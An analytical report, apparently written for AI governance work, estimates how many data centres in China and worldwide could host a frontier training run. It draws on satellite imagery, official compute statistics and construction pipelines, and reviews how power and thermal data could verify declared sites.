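China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regularly publishes a national total for "intelligent computing", its term for AI computing capacity. The total reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026), an article on the ministry's previous briefing, specifies 16-bit operations. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so the September total equals about 2.6 million H100e.

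Local announcements often omit the number format, which leaves a site's capacity uncertain. Officials in Xinjiang, for example, have advertised a data center with 24,000 petaflops. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* equates this to about 12,000 H100s, which is correct for 8-bit operations. If the officials meant 16-bit operations, the site has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

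Official totals have also risen faster than analysts expected. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives a total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 and cites a year-end forecast of 1,037. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the National Data Administration, another government agency, later put the year-end total at 1,590. Some of the difference may come from broader reporting rather than new chips.

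The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares an earlier ministry total with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, and raises the possibility of a "dark pool" of computing. The difference is poor evidence of hidden machines, because the Top500 measures 64-bit arithmetic on systems whose owners choose to enter and therefore leaves out most commercial AI data centers in every country.

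The most useful official figure for counting sites is the number of facilities with more than 10,000 AI accelerator cards. The latest count is 52, as of the end of June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026). The National Data Administration counted 42 "large intelligent computing clusters" six months earlier, but it may have used a different definition.

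Ten thousand Chinese chips are far too few for a frontier run. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* rates an Ascend 910B at about a third of an H100 and a 910C at about three-quarters. A cluster of 10,000 would therefore have between 3,400 and 7,700 H100e and would need six to thirteen years to perform 10²⁷ operations. Some of the 52 facilities are much larger than the minimum, but the ministry does not say which. Even if the 52 held all of China's official AI capacity in June, they would average only about 42,000 H100e each.

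### Local project lists and company statements

Provinces and cities publish lists of the projects they have signed, along with the planned investment. These lists help identify sites to examine, but a listed data center may not have been built or may not have any chips. The plans covered by Tom's Hardware describe 39 data centers that would use 115,000 Nvidia chips subject to export restrictions, including 80,500 at one site. Even if its developers obtained all of those chips, that site would have less than half the capacity needed for the frontier run.

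Companies and state media sometimes give the size of a cluster but not the chip model. Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026) reports 60,000 domestic chips at a supercomputing center in Zhengzhou. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, those chips could equal 10,000 H100e if they came from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon, or 46,000 if they were Ascend 910Cs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Meituan's claim is evidence of a large cluster, but an analyst would still have to locate it.

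The Chinese government has much better records. Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Laboratory, said in July 2026 that a single database covers 70% of the country's computing resources and shows each center's operating status in real time, IT之家 reported. The National Data Administration uses the database. China could use it to declare its sites quickly under a treaty, though an inspector would have to check whether the missing 30% included anything important.

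### Huawei's Horinger campus

The Horinger campus shows how much an outside analyst can learn without such access. It is in the Horinger New Area, a development zone of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. The campus has West, South and North zones, and workers began clearing land for all three in October 2023, after an official ceremony.

Epoch AI used high-resolution satellite images to work out when each building started operating. It looked first for a finished structure and then for signs that the cooling towers were running, such as vapor or the colored smears of spinning fans.

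| Image date | Evidence that a building was operating | Campus total |
|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1: finished structure, moving fans | 42 MW, 19,000 H100e |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4: finished structure, moving fans, parked cars | 87 MW, 41,000 H100e |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5: finished structure, moving fans | 170 MW, 81,000 H100e |

An image from March 2026 shows why the analysts wanted more than one sign. Water vapor above some of Building 1's towers suggested that it was still running. Building 4 had its cooling towers by then, but there was no vapor above them and a crane still stood over the building, so Epoch AI concluded that it wasn't yet running at full capacity. The evidence from May doesn't mention the crane, but it does include cars between the building and its generators.

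These signs show when a building is running, but the analysts had to infer what it was running from the amount of cooling. The West and South zones have enough cooling for densely packed AI servers. The North Zone does not, so Epoch AI left it out of its AI total. This inference is reasonable because AI chips produce a lot of heat in a small space, but it would be wrong if Huawei spread AI chips thinly through the North Zone, and it would need revisiting if Huawei added cooling equipment there. Huawei's documents provide some support for counting the rest of the campus toward the AI total. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that the documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

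To estimate the power in use, Epoch AI combined its cooling model with company disclosures, then reduced each building's capacity to allow for empty racks, using an occupancy rate of about 76% reported for the Horinger New Area as a whole. This lowers the estimate for the three operating buildings from about 224 MW to 170 MW. With Building 2, which Epoch AI expects to start in December 2026, the reduced total is close to Cottier and Bye's figure of up to 286 MW for the campus.

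The conversion to 81,000 H100e depends on the mix of Huawei chips. That much computing capacity would take about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs or 240,000 of the older 910Bs. The occupancy rate is an average for the whole area, so it may not be accurate for Huawei's own buildings. But even if every rack were full, the campus would have only about 107,000 H100e, well short of the frontier threshold.

### Telling Huawei's campus from its neighbors

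Banks and telecom companies also run many data centers in the Horinger New Area. From above, a bank's data center has the same basic features as an AI site, but an analyst can often rule it out because ordinary servers need less cooling for the same floor area. Knowing the owner also helps, since a bank has an obvious reason to store its records there.

Ownership is less useful for telecom companies. Baxtel's *Inner Mongolia Data Center Market*, a commercial directory, lists ten operating China Telecom sites with 200 MW in total and eight China Mobile sites with 120 MW. The averages, 20 MW and 15 MW per site, are far too small for a frontier run. But China Mobile's center in the Horinger New Area has about 20,000 AI cards, and Xinhua's *一个万卡智算集群构建“超级大脑”* (2026) reports that its longest uninterrupted training run lasted 22 days. An analyst would be wrong to dismiss the center as an ordinary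 telecom site or to treat signs of training there as suspicious.

If the 20,000 cards are Ascend chips, they would amount to 6,700 to 15,400 H100e, so the center is not a frontier candidate by itself. Its operator also schedules work to match the supply of renewable power, adding training when solar power is plentiful and running other jobs at night when wind power is. A change in the center's power use may therefore reflect the weather rather than the start of a new training run.

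Place names can also mislead. The official "Horinger Data Center Cluster" includes parks in both Hohhot and Ulanqab and had 273,000 petaflops of AI capacity in May 2026, according to China Daily. At 16-bit precision, that is about 276,000 H100e, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus. Attributing the cluster's total to the campus would wrongly make the campus a frontier candidate.

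### Ulanqab

Cheap wind and solar power and a cold climate have attracted data centers to Ulanqab, a city about 350 km from Beijing. *31 data centers settle in 'Grassland Cloud Valley'* (China Daily, 2024) reported 31 there in January 2024. By the end of 2025 the city had attracted 84 projects, according to *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (Caixin Global, 2026). *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* (Zhang, 2026) reports 109 signed projects in the city's main high-tech zone, 22 of them under construction.

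A count of about 100 sites therefore includes contracts and construction sites as well as working data centers. In August 2026, The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* described more than thirty data centers visible on a drive through the zone. That figure is rough, but it is probably closer than 100 to the number in operation.

Electricity records give a better limit on the number of sites. Caixin Global reports that internet data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, up 85% from a year earlier. That is an average of 0.92 GW, including cooling. If the data centers' total power is 1.2 times their IT power, this could supply at most five sites running at 160 MW of IT power, or about seven running at 70% of that capacity. The real number must be lower, because dozens of smaller facilities also use this electricity.

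Ulanqab's official computing capacity is lower still relative to its power. Zhang puts it at 190,000 petaflops, more than 90% of it for AI. At 16-bit precision, the AI share is equivalent to between 173,000 and 192,000 H100e for the entire city, about the amount needed for a single frontier site. Ordinary servers or H20 chips would explain the high power use for so little computing, if the city has many of them.

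These totals are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that VNET has 123,000 H100e there. That would be about two-thirds of the city's AI capacity, yet Caixin Global reports that Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of Ulanqab's data centers. Epoch AI assumes that VNET's buildings contain Ascend 910C chips. If they contain H20s instead, 221 MW would support only about 42,000 H100e. The city's figures could also be out of date or incomplete.

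Sources also conflict on VNET's opening date. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that the first phase has been operating since October 2024. Epoch AI's image from February 2025 shows five buildings under construction, none with a complete roof. According to Epoch AI, the first building began operating in July 2025, three months after it was completed. Xinhua's date may refer to a different VNET building in Ulanqab. If it refers to one of these five, the image is better evidence than the news report.

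The tracker also listed no Alibaba site in Ulanqab in September, which is probably an omission, because Alibaba has a large share of the city's data centers. If Alibaba uses nearly half the electricity as well, it has more than 0.4 GW there. That could be one or two candidates, or none if the company divides it among many small campuses.

Some much larger projects are under way. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* describes a new campus by Envision Group, a renewable energy company, designed for up to a million AI chips and more than 2 GW. That power capacity is over twice the average load of all of Ulanqab's data centers in early 2026, so the design figure does not measure what the campus contains now.

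### Idle and half-empty centers

According to the ministry, 71.4% of racks nationwide were in use at the end of June 2026. "In use" here translates *shangjia lü*, the share of racks with equipment installed, so the figure does not measure how heavily that equipment is used. In Ulanqab, companies had built 720,000 racks and were operating 460,000 of them, or 64%.

*人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, found that actual use varies widely among AI computing centers. It singled out centers built by local governments or state-owned investment companies as needing to become more useful. Central authorities are also worried about excess construction. Large projects now need national approval before construction begins, according to BloombergNEF research described in The Star's *China is building an AI future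 far from its biggest cities* (2026).

An idle data center belongs in the count if its chips are installed and it lacks only customers. It may even be an attractive host for covert training, because the operator would not have to displace anyone. A center with empty racks does not belong in the count yet, but analysts should keep large ones on a separate watch list, since an owner could fill an empty building with chips much faster than a rival could build a new one.

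Most occupied racks in China probably hold ordinary servers. China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, according to Global Times. Chinese statistics conventionally allow 2.5 kW per rack, which gives about 34 GW of capacity, or 25 GW at 71.4% occupancy. The official AI total at that time was 1.6 million H100e, which would need only about 4 GW at 2.4 kW per H100e, the average for the three listed sites. A search based on power alone would therefore mostly find data centers with few or no AI chips.

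### How many sites China's chips could fill

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1 million of that was in data centers abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, which leaves 1.8 million in China:

- 904,000 H100e from Chinese chipmakers, led by Huawei
- 460,000 from legal imports
- 452,000 from smuggled chips

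This is close to the 1.6 million H100e implied by the official total for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 2 million. The smuggled portion is the least certain of the three, and Epoch AI puts it at 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Smuggled Nvidia chips would be especially useful for a hidden facility because they need less power than Huawei's. But one frontier site would need 186,000 H100e, or 28% of Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggled chips. Its operator would have to gather them from a market that supplies many buyers.

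Domestic chip production cannot fill many such sites quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) notes that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. 160,000 of these chips would provide about 78,000 H100e at the conversion rate implied by Epoch AI's projection for Horinger. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference.

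China's chip stock limits how many sites it could have, just as the global stock limits the worldwide number. The official total of 2.6 million H100e could fill at most 14 sites with 186,000 each. If China instead has 10% of the 42 million H100e sold worldwide, the limit is 22. The table uses the official total. The upper end of its first two ranges assumes that half of China's AI capacity is in sites just large enough to qualify. This is generous, since the largest of the three listed sites has 123,000 H100e.

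| Size threshold | Listed by Epoch AI | Ceiling from chips | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186,000 H100e (10²⁷ operations in 90 days) | 0 | 14 | 0–7 |
| 160 MW of IT power for AI | 3 | 39 | 3–20 |
| 19,000 H100e (10²⁶ operations in 90 days) | 3 | About 140 | 3–50 |

The upper end of the last range comes from the ministry's count of 52 facilities with more than 10,000 cards. A site would need at least 25,000 Ascend 910Cs to reach 19,000 H100e, so many of the 52 probably fall short. But a few sites with smuggled chips from Nvidia's newest generations could qualify with fewer than 10,000 cards, and the ministry's count may exclude military facilities. The lower end is almost certainly too low, because about nine-tenths of China's AI capacity is at sites that Epoch AI has not listed.

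The worldwide estimate of about 50 already includes the frontier candidates. These candidates exclude data centers that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that the companies could use the rented data centers for large training runs, citing the delay in communicating with China. This objection is weak because most of the communication in a training run is among chips in the same data center. A Chinese developer could therefore conduct a hidden run in Malaysia, and a search limited to China would miss it.

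## Construction pipelines and the growth of the count

The counts so far are for late 2026 and will soon be out of date. The growth rates analysts quote most often are a poor guide to how soon, because they don't measure the number of sites.

### Three growth rates

The most familiar growth rate is for total computing capacity. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, estimates that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

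The record for computing capacity at a single data center has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Power has grown more slowly because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

Neither rate describes the number of candidate sites. The three quantities are related as follows:

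total capacity = number of sites × average capacity per site

If every existing site tripled in size and nobody built a new one, the combined size of all sites and the size of the largest would both triple. The number of sites above a fixed size threshold would also rise, because some smaller sites would grow past it, but not necessarily by the same factor. Measuring growth in the number of candidate sites therefore requires counting the sites above the threshold at different dates.

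### Counting sites by operating date

Epoch AI's records date each stage of a site's growth, so they can be used to count how many of today's listed sites were already large in earlier years. The counts below are original calculations, based for 55 sites on the IT power in Globaia's copy of the data. For the sites with the largest planned capacity, they are based on Epoch AI's dated estimates of computing capacity, converted to power at a ratio typical of the owner's chips. The figures for 2024 and 2025 could therefore be off by one or two sites.

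| Capacity in operation | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Autumn 2026, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW or more | 12 | 33 | 59 |
| 100 MW or more | 6 | 23 | 44 |
| 160 MW or more | 2 | 15 | 29 |
| 300 MW or more | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 186,000 H100e or more | 0 | 9 | 23 |

The number of listed sites above 100 MW almost quadrupled in 2025 and nearly doubled again in about nine months of 2026. At the end of 2024, no listed site had the 186,000 H100e needed to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Colossus 1 in Memphis was the first to pass that threshold, in February 2025.

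The counts use the dates on which Epoch AI judged each building to be running. The chart in Globaia's *The Build-out* instead connects observations with straight lines, which can make a site seem large too early. For example, it shows a Meta site in Hillsboro, Oregon, passing 100 MW in March 2024, but Epoch AI's records show one 45 MW building running there until that November, when three more brought the site to 180 MW.

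Most of the recent growth came from the expansion of existing sites. Among the 55 sites with dated power figures, nine passed 160 MW in 2026. Seven of those were already running at the end of 2025, including Alibaba's site in Hebei and Google's in Mesa, Arizona. The other two were new Meta data centers in Indiana and Minnesota.

An analyst who tracks sites of 40 MW or more will have identified most of the next year's candidates in advance, which makes a catalogue easier to maintain. But each expanded site is another place that could host a hidden run, so a search for such runs has more sites to cover.

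### Two biases in the series

Epoch AI's tracker listed 13 sites when it launched in November 2025 and 99 a year later. This increase overstates the growth in the world's data centers, because at least 33 of the sites now listed were already running with 50 MW or more at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI hadn't yet added most of them. The number of running sites above 50 MW less than doubled while the list grew almost eightfold.

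Sorting sites by operating date instead of discovery date removes most of this bias. Separating new entries from expansion also helps. In November 2026, Epoch AI's listed total rose from 15.1 GW at 96 sites to 15.7 GW at 99, but half of the added capacity came from Colossus 2, which was already on the list.

The count is also biased in the early years because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. This makes the 2024 count too low and the growth since then look too fast.

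Suppose the list lacks ten older sites that had at least 100 MW throughout. The true counts would then be 16, 33 and 54 instead of 6, 23 and 44. Growth in 2025 would fall from almost fourfold to about twofold, and growth in 2026 from 1.9-fold to 1.6-fold. The number of sites added each year would stay the same, so additions per year are a safer basis for a projection than percentage growth.

The most recent figures probably leave out some sites that opened in mid-2026 and have not yet been added to the list. Several listed openings are also estimates, based on images of nearly finished buildings.

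Synergy Research Group's count of hyperscale data centers does not focus on recent openings, and it grew much more slowly, by about 14% in the first three quarters of 2025 and 20% over the whole year.

The two series are compatible. Synergy's count already included many older and smaller sites, so 224 additions in a year raise the total by only a fifth. In absolute terms, it grew much faster than the number of listed AI sites above 160 MW, which rose by 13 in 2025. A searcher whose instruments can't distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers must search a set of sites that is growing slowly in percentage terms but is already very large.

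### Planned sites

Announcements give an early view of which data centers may open by 2028. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts 377 publicly announced projects that plan to use more than 100 MW, with 250 from 2021–2024 and 127 from 2025. The pace has since increased, and Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 more in the first half of 2026.

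Few of these projects are running. Among the 250 proposals from 2021–2024, Uptime Institute classed the progress as follows in January 2026:

| Status | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Early phases live | 12% | 30 |
| Early phases not yet live | 37% | 93 |
| Uncertain, delayed or stalled | 48% | 120 |
| Canceled | 3% | 8 |

Uptime's count of 30 live projects is broadly consistent with the 23 listed AI sites that had at least 100 MW at the end of 2025. Uptime's number should be somewhat higher because it includes data centers without AI chips and projects whose first phase is much smaller than the final plan.

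Uptime expects half of all the proposals to be built, which would be about 230 of the 461 proposed up to mid-2026. Almost 60% of the power planned in 2025 was for AI. If the same share holds for the number of sites, roughly 130 of them would be AI data centers, although some would open after 2028. The number could be lower, because AI projects tend to be larger than others and so may account for a smaller share of sites than of power.

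The planned power is much less credible than the number of projects. The 2025 proposals add up to 181 GW, twice the total for 2024 and more than four times what all AI chips sold through September 2026 need. They average 1.4 GW each, and one campus in Amarillo, Texas, is supposed to reach 11 GW. Uptime expects operators to use only a quarter of the planned power, since half the projects won't be built and half of the rest will fall short of their full size.

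Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) has a much longer list, with almost 1,500 future large data centers worldwide as of July 2026. Nearly half are in the United States, where they would add about 45 GW of IT capacity. They would average only about 60 MW each, so most would be too small to host the frontier run alone. Even if developers put all 45 GW into sites of exactly 160 MW, there would be about 280 such sites.

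Synergy's list contains many ordinary data centers of moderate size, while Uptime's contains fewer but much more ambitious projects, so the longer pipeline does not imply more candidates. Counting every entry on either list as a future candidate would greatly exaggerate the growth in the number of candidates.

### Delays and cancellations

Developers often miss their announced dates. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline Climate, a data firm, warned that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, and another 5 GW was being built. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were also late.

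Sightline's database contained only nine canceled projects, and the number that opened was still rising. Uptime's cancellation rate was also low, at 3%. A delay moves a site into the next year's count instead of removing it as a cancellation would, so the evidence supports a lower estimate for 2027 more strongly than one for 2028. However, many of the projects that Uptime lists as uncertain or stalled could still be canceled.

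Satellite images show that some delays are only a few months long. Cipher Mining, which moved into AI hosting from cryptocurrency, said it would deliver 168 MW in Texas by September 2026. The building looked complete in a July image but had no power yet, and Epoch AI now expects it to open in December, according to Globaia's copy of the records. At a CoreWeave site in Muskogee, Oklahoma, an April image showed little progress over the previous four months. Other projects have finished early. Epoch AI judged that a Meta site in Temple, Texas, was operating in December 2025, three months before the completion date in a state filing.

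Epoch AI's forecasts have been too optimistic even five months ahead. In June 2026, it expected four sites to each reach about a million H100e by mid-November. Its late-November figures show that only two did, Colossus 2 with 1,475,000 and Stargate Abilene with 1,019,000. Meta's Prometheus had 770,000. The fourth, a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was not among the five largest sites, so it had less than 769,000 and may not have opened at all.

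Build times limit how quickly the count can change. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the large facilities in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. Most sites opening in 2027 should therefore already be visibly under construction, while many opening in late 2028 may still be empty land.

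Converting an existing building can be much faster than building a new one. SpaceXAI turned a former Electrolux factory into its Colossus 1 data center, and the first significant training run there began less than four months after work started. A searcher who looks only for cleared land would miss a project like that, so an operator trying to hide a facility has a reason to choose an existing building.

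### Fixed and moving thresholds

Whether the number of candidates is growing depends on how the size threshold changes. With a fixed threshold of 160 MW, the listed count rose from 2 to 29 in less than two years. The trend is very different if the threshold rises with the size of the largest site.

Suppose a candidate must have at least half the computing capacity of the largest data center at the time:

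| Date | Largest site | Threshold | Listed sites that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 50,000 H100e | About 8 |
| End of 2025 | 470,000 H100e | 235,000 H100e | About 6 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,475,000 H100e | 738,000 H100e | 5 |

The number of data centers that could train a frontier model fell slightly while the world's total computing capacity grew several-fold. The capacity of the largest data center and the world total have both doubled about every seven months, so the largest site's share of the total has stayed roughly the same. This leaves little room for the number of comparable sites to grow.

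The half-size rule is arbitrary, but a lower threshold gives a similar result. The 186,000 H100e requirement is currently about one-eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. About 32 listed sites had at least one-eighth of the largest site's capacity at the end of 2025, compared with at least 23 in autumn 2026.

A threshold tied to the largest training runs could rise even faster. If the computation in frontier runs keeps growing fivefold a year, the threshold for a run of the same length would rise from 186,000 H100e today to 930,000 in a year. Only Colossus 2 and Abilene have that many now.

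A rising threshold suits an agreement that covers only models at the frontier of their time. Few sites could train such a model, and nearly all of them are well known. A law or treaty that bans training runs above a fixed number of operations needs a fixed threshold in H100e instead. At the historical rate of chip improvement, the power needed to reach that threshold would fall from 160 MW today to about 90 MW by the end of 2028.

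Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Narvik, Norway, to have 265,000 H100e on only 92 MW when its first buildings open with Nvidia's Rubin chips. That is well above the computing threshold, but a searcher still using the old power threshold of 160 MW would miss the site.

The count would grow fastest under an agreement that tried to restrict a fixed level of capability. The power needed to reach that level would fall to about 10 MW in two years, so the count would grow to include many ordinary-sized data centers, most of which already exist.

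### Projections to the end of 2028

According to the construction schedules in Globaia's copy of the data, about 57 of the 86 sites listed in September 2026 will have at least 160 MW by the end of 2028, up from 29 now, and about 54 will have at least 186,000 H100e, up from 23. These figures include only sites where Epoch AI had already found construction or firm plans, so they leave out projects that start later. Globaia likewise notes that the plateau in its chart after 2029 marks the end of the data and is not a forecast.

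The listed sites above 160 MW average about 350 MW today, and the same schedules imply an average of about 575 MW by the end of 2028. Much of the new power will therefore go into expanding existing candidates.

The projections below start from the worldwide estimate of about 50 candidates and keep the threshold at 160 MW. Nearly 20 listed sites a year have recently crossed that threshold. If unlisted sites are growing in proportion, the worldwide rate is about 35 a year. This is higher than the earlier estimate of 21 a year from capital spending, mainly because that estimate left out existing sites that expand past the threshold.

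| Scenario | Assumption | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Additions fall to half the recent rate | 70 | 90 |
| Middle | Additions continue at about 35 a year | 95 | 130 |
| High | The number of candidates doubles every year | 120 | 240 |

At an average of 575 MW each, the 130 sites in the middle scenario would have about 75 GW of power. If they held three-quarters of the world's AI capacity, the world total would be about 100 GW. The world had about 40 GW in September 2026, and spending at the present level would add roughly 26 GW a year, which leads to almost the same total. The middle scenario therefore requires construction to continue at about its present pace.

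By the same calculation, the low scenario needs about 70 GW, which the industry could reach even if it added capacity at half the present pace. Growth could slow that much if shortages of power and equipment persist, or if investors lose confidence and the stalled projects on Uptime's list never recover. The high scenario needs more than 180 GW, which is about what the world would need if computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year, and chips kept improving at their historical rate. Growth of 3.3-fold a year would need more than 300 GW. The high scenario looks less likely than the low one, because even 180 GW would require companies to add far more power each year than they do now, and many projects are already waiting for electricity.

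The starting estimate adds more uncertainty than any one year's delays. The plausible range today is 30 to 95 sites, and scaling the middle scenario in proportion gives 80 to 250 by the end of 2028. A searcher could narrow that range considerably by identifying more of the existing sites.

The count would not grow nearly as much if the threshold were set at half the size of the largest site. Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion would be the largest site in January 2028, with 3.7 million H100e, making the threshold about 1.85 million. Four sites with published projections would qualify: Hyperion, the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Google's Goodnight site and Stargate UAE. A few others, such as Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, have enough planned power to qualify, but the total would probably remain below ten.

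## Verification research: what power and imagery can tell apart

The examples so far have assumed a false alarm rate of 10%. No published study appears to have measured that rate for covert training, but researchers have tested parts of the problem. They have tested methods for telling data centers from other industrial sites, AI data centers from ordinary ones, and training from serving users. Each of these tasks is harder than the one before it.

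### Data centers and other industry

Large data centers are fairly easy to recognize from above because of their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that a satellite-image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

This result is encouraging because a site that can host a frontier run on its own has at least sixteen times as much power as Clymer's 10 MW dividing line. But a searcher also needs to know the false positive rate, since a classifier that flagged every large building would find every data center. A small sample also leaves the detection rate uncertain, since even 30 successes out of 30 would be consistent with a true miss rate of almost 10%.

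A data center with 10,000 H100 chips needs only about 2,000 m², but it has large cooling towers or chillers. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that, in surveys, 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of big towers beside a small building is therefore unusual. At the same density, though, a 160 MW site would cover about 32,000 m². Cooling towers are common on buildings that large, so an analyst would also have to judge how much cooling the site has.

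Researchers often use images to confirm the locations of known data centers rather than to find new ones. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) started with known addresses and checked that each fell on a building that could plausibly be a hyperscale data center. It warns that an address may belong to a different building on the campus, and that new sites may not appear in the images yet. This kind of check can't measure how many false alarms a search would produce, because the researchers already had reason to believe each address was a data center.

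Automated detectors of other industrial sites give a rough idea of what might be possible. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) includes a test on fracking wells. In high-resolution commercial images, one detector found 94% of the wells, and 90% of its detections were correct. With free Sentinel-2 images, it found 88%. In the commercial images, it made about ten false detections for every 100 wells, so far fewer than 90% of its detections would be correct in a search for something much rarer.

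Thermal images can show whether a site is running. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising because computers give off a lot of heat, which is difficult to mask. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data center building that was supposed to have started operating in October 2025. The cooling units on the roof were uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building wasn't running.

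SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises satellite images at 3.5-meter resolution, which can show which substations and cooling units are active. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. A bitcoin mine is also a large building full of hot computers, so heat alone would not distinguish it from an AI data center. SynMax and SatVu sell monitoring services, and their examples cover known sites, so they provide no false alarm rate either.

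Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centers draw a large, steady load day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings follows the working day. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, refrigerated buildings and factories that run continuously also have steady loads. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the EIA has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with an estimated 10,275 MW in total. At most 64 of them could have 160 MW each, and the real number must be lower because many are small. Still, that ceiling for one industry in one country exceeds the central estimate of 50 frontier candidates worldwide. An analyst would also have to keep checking the mines, since some mining companies have moved into AI.

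Power data is more useful when a state has declared its data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests using electrical grid data to look for data centers that the state left out. A government may not want to reveal the details of its grid, so the paper proposes a secure computer system that compares both sides' data without showing either side the other's. Even then, the results could reveal something about the grid or about how much the other side already knew.

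### AI and ordinary data centers

Satellite images are much less useful for identifying the chips inside a data center than for finding the building. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which might look distinctive, but they expect other powerful chips to still work with air cooling.

In 2024, more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI, according to an estimate cited in a paper from that year. AI's share is probably much larger now. The AI chips sold through September 2026 need about 40 GW of IT power, while IDCA puts the consumption of all data centers at 67.7 GW. These figures measure different things, but a large data center chosen at random is clearly more likely to contain AI chips than it was in 2024. An analyst who guesses "AI" will therefore be right more often,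 even if satellite images are no better at distinguishing AI data centers from others.

Epoch AI's methods largely support Scher and Thiergart's judgment, since its analysts usually infer chip type from evidence other than images. They did use the amount of cooling to exclude one zone of Huawei's Horinger campus, but nobody seems to have tested how often that kind of inference is wrong.

Heat and total electricity use add little, since ordinary servers produce the same signals. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the number of operations a site performed from its energy use. Computers drawing 160 MW for a 90-day frontier run use about 350 GWh of electricity. That is enough for 10²⁷ operations on hardware as efficient as that at Colossus 2, but only about 4 × 10²⁶ on Horinger's hardware. The estimate therefore requires knowing the type of chip, which is what the searcher is trying to find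 out. Wasil and colleagues also caution that coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

Researchers could measure the error rate fairly easily. Analysts would sort a sample of large data centers into AI and ordinary sites using only images, and the operators would then disclose what was inside. No one appears to have published such a test.

### Training and serving users

Images alone don't show whether a data center is training a model or answering users. Electric power is more promising, because it rises and falls regularly during training. At each step, thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then draw less while they exchange results, in a cycle that typically repeats about once a second. When chips serve users, requests arrive at different times, so power fluctuates much less regularly.

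Measurements in cloud data centers show part of this difference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of headroom, the gap between the power equipment draws and its rated maximum. That study found that training left only about 3% headroom because its power peaks coincided, while inference left about 21%. These are averages, so they do not show how often an analyst would mistake a busy inference site for a training site.

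Earlier research was pessimistic about identifying training from power use. Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult against a determined state. Harack and colleagues wrote that even detailed power data from equipment inside a data center could not yet reliably identify its workload, whether or not the operator tried to disguise it. Two studies from autumn 2026 give reason for more optimism, although neither used measurements from a whole data center.

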